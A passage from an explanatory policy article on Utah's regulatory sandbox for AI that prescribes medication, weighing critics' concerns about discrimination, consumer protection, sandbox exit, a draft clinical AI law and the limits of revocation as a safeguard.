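On discrimination, Utah's agreements contradict the broadest version of Public Citizen's claim. Companies must still follow every law that an agreement does not expressly waive, and neither agreement lists discrimination law among its waivers. Patients can still sue, and Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. One clause that preserves legal remedies refers only to people who are "physically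 harmed", so it would not cover an uninjured person whom the AI wrongly turned away. That person probably keeps any discrimination claim, because the agreement does not waive discrimination law, but clearer wording would remove the doubt.

Public Citizen has a stronger case on consumer protection. Utah relaxes medical licensing, which is meant to protect consumers by keeping unqualified people from prescribing drugs. It has substituted other safeguards, such as physician review, a restricted list of drugs, and malpractice insurance or the means to self-insure. The pilots are supposed to test whether these safeguards work as well as licensing, so the patients in them bear some of the risk that the safeguards fall short.

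The federal proposals are more vulnerable to this criticism. The SANDBOX Act does not name discrimination among the risks that agencies must weigh, and an overworked agency could lose a protective rule by failing to reply in time. Britain's government has at least promised red lines for its AI Growth Lab.

Skerry also warns that companies never really leave a sandbox. When the terms of Canada's crypto sandbox expired, some firms could not comply with ordinary law, and regulators had to choose between shutting them down and making the exemption permanent. Utah may soon face a similar choice. On 24 November 2026 its AI office published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. The draft covers three kinds of system, including AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" by a clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it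 writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

This is the kind of regulatory learning that Nabil wants, and it would apply to every company instead of only selected ones. The draft would also hold companies responsible as healthcare providers and would not shield them from malpractice claims. But the office published it only seven weeks after Nolla's pilot was announced, too early for much evidence from new prescriptions. The office describes the text as "not set in stone", and legislators could wait for results from Nolla's later stages before deciding on systems that prescribe alone.

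Revocation is in principle the strongest safeguard that supporters cite, because Utah can stop a pilot at any time. It works only if the office learns that something is wrong. Physicians may report a dangerous prescription and patients may complain about a bad reaction, but a patient cannot see whether the AI makes more mistakes with people of a different age or skin colour. The office would have to ask the companies for error rates for each group.
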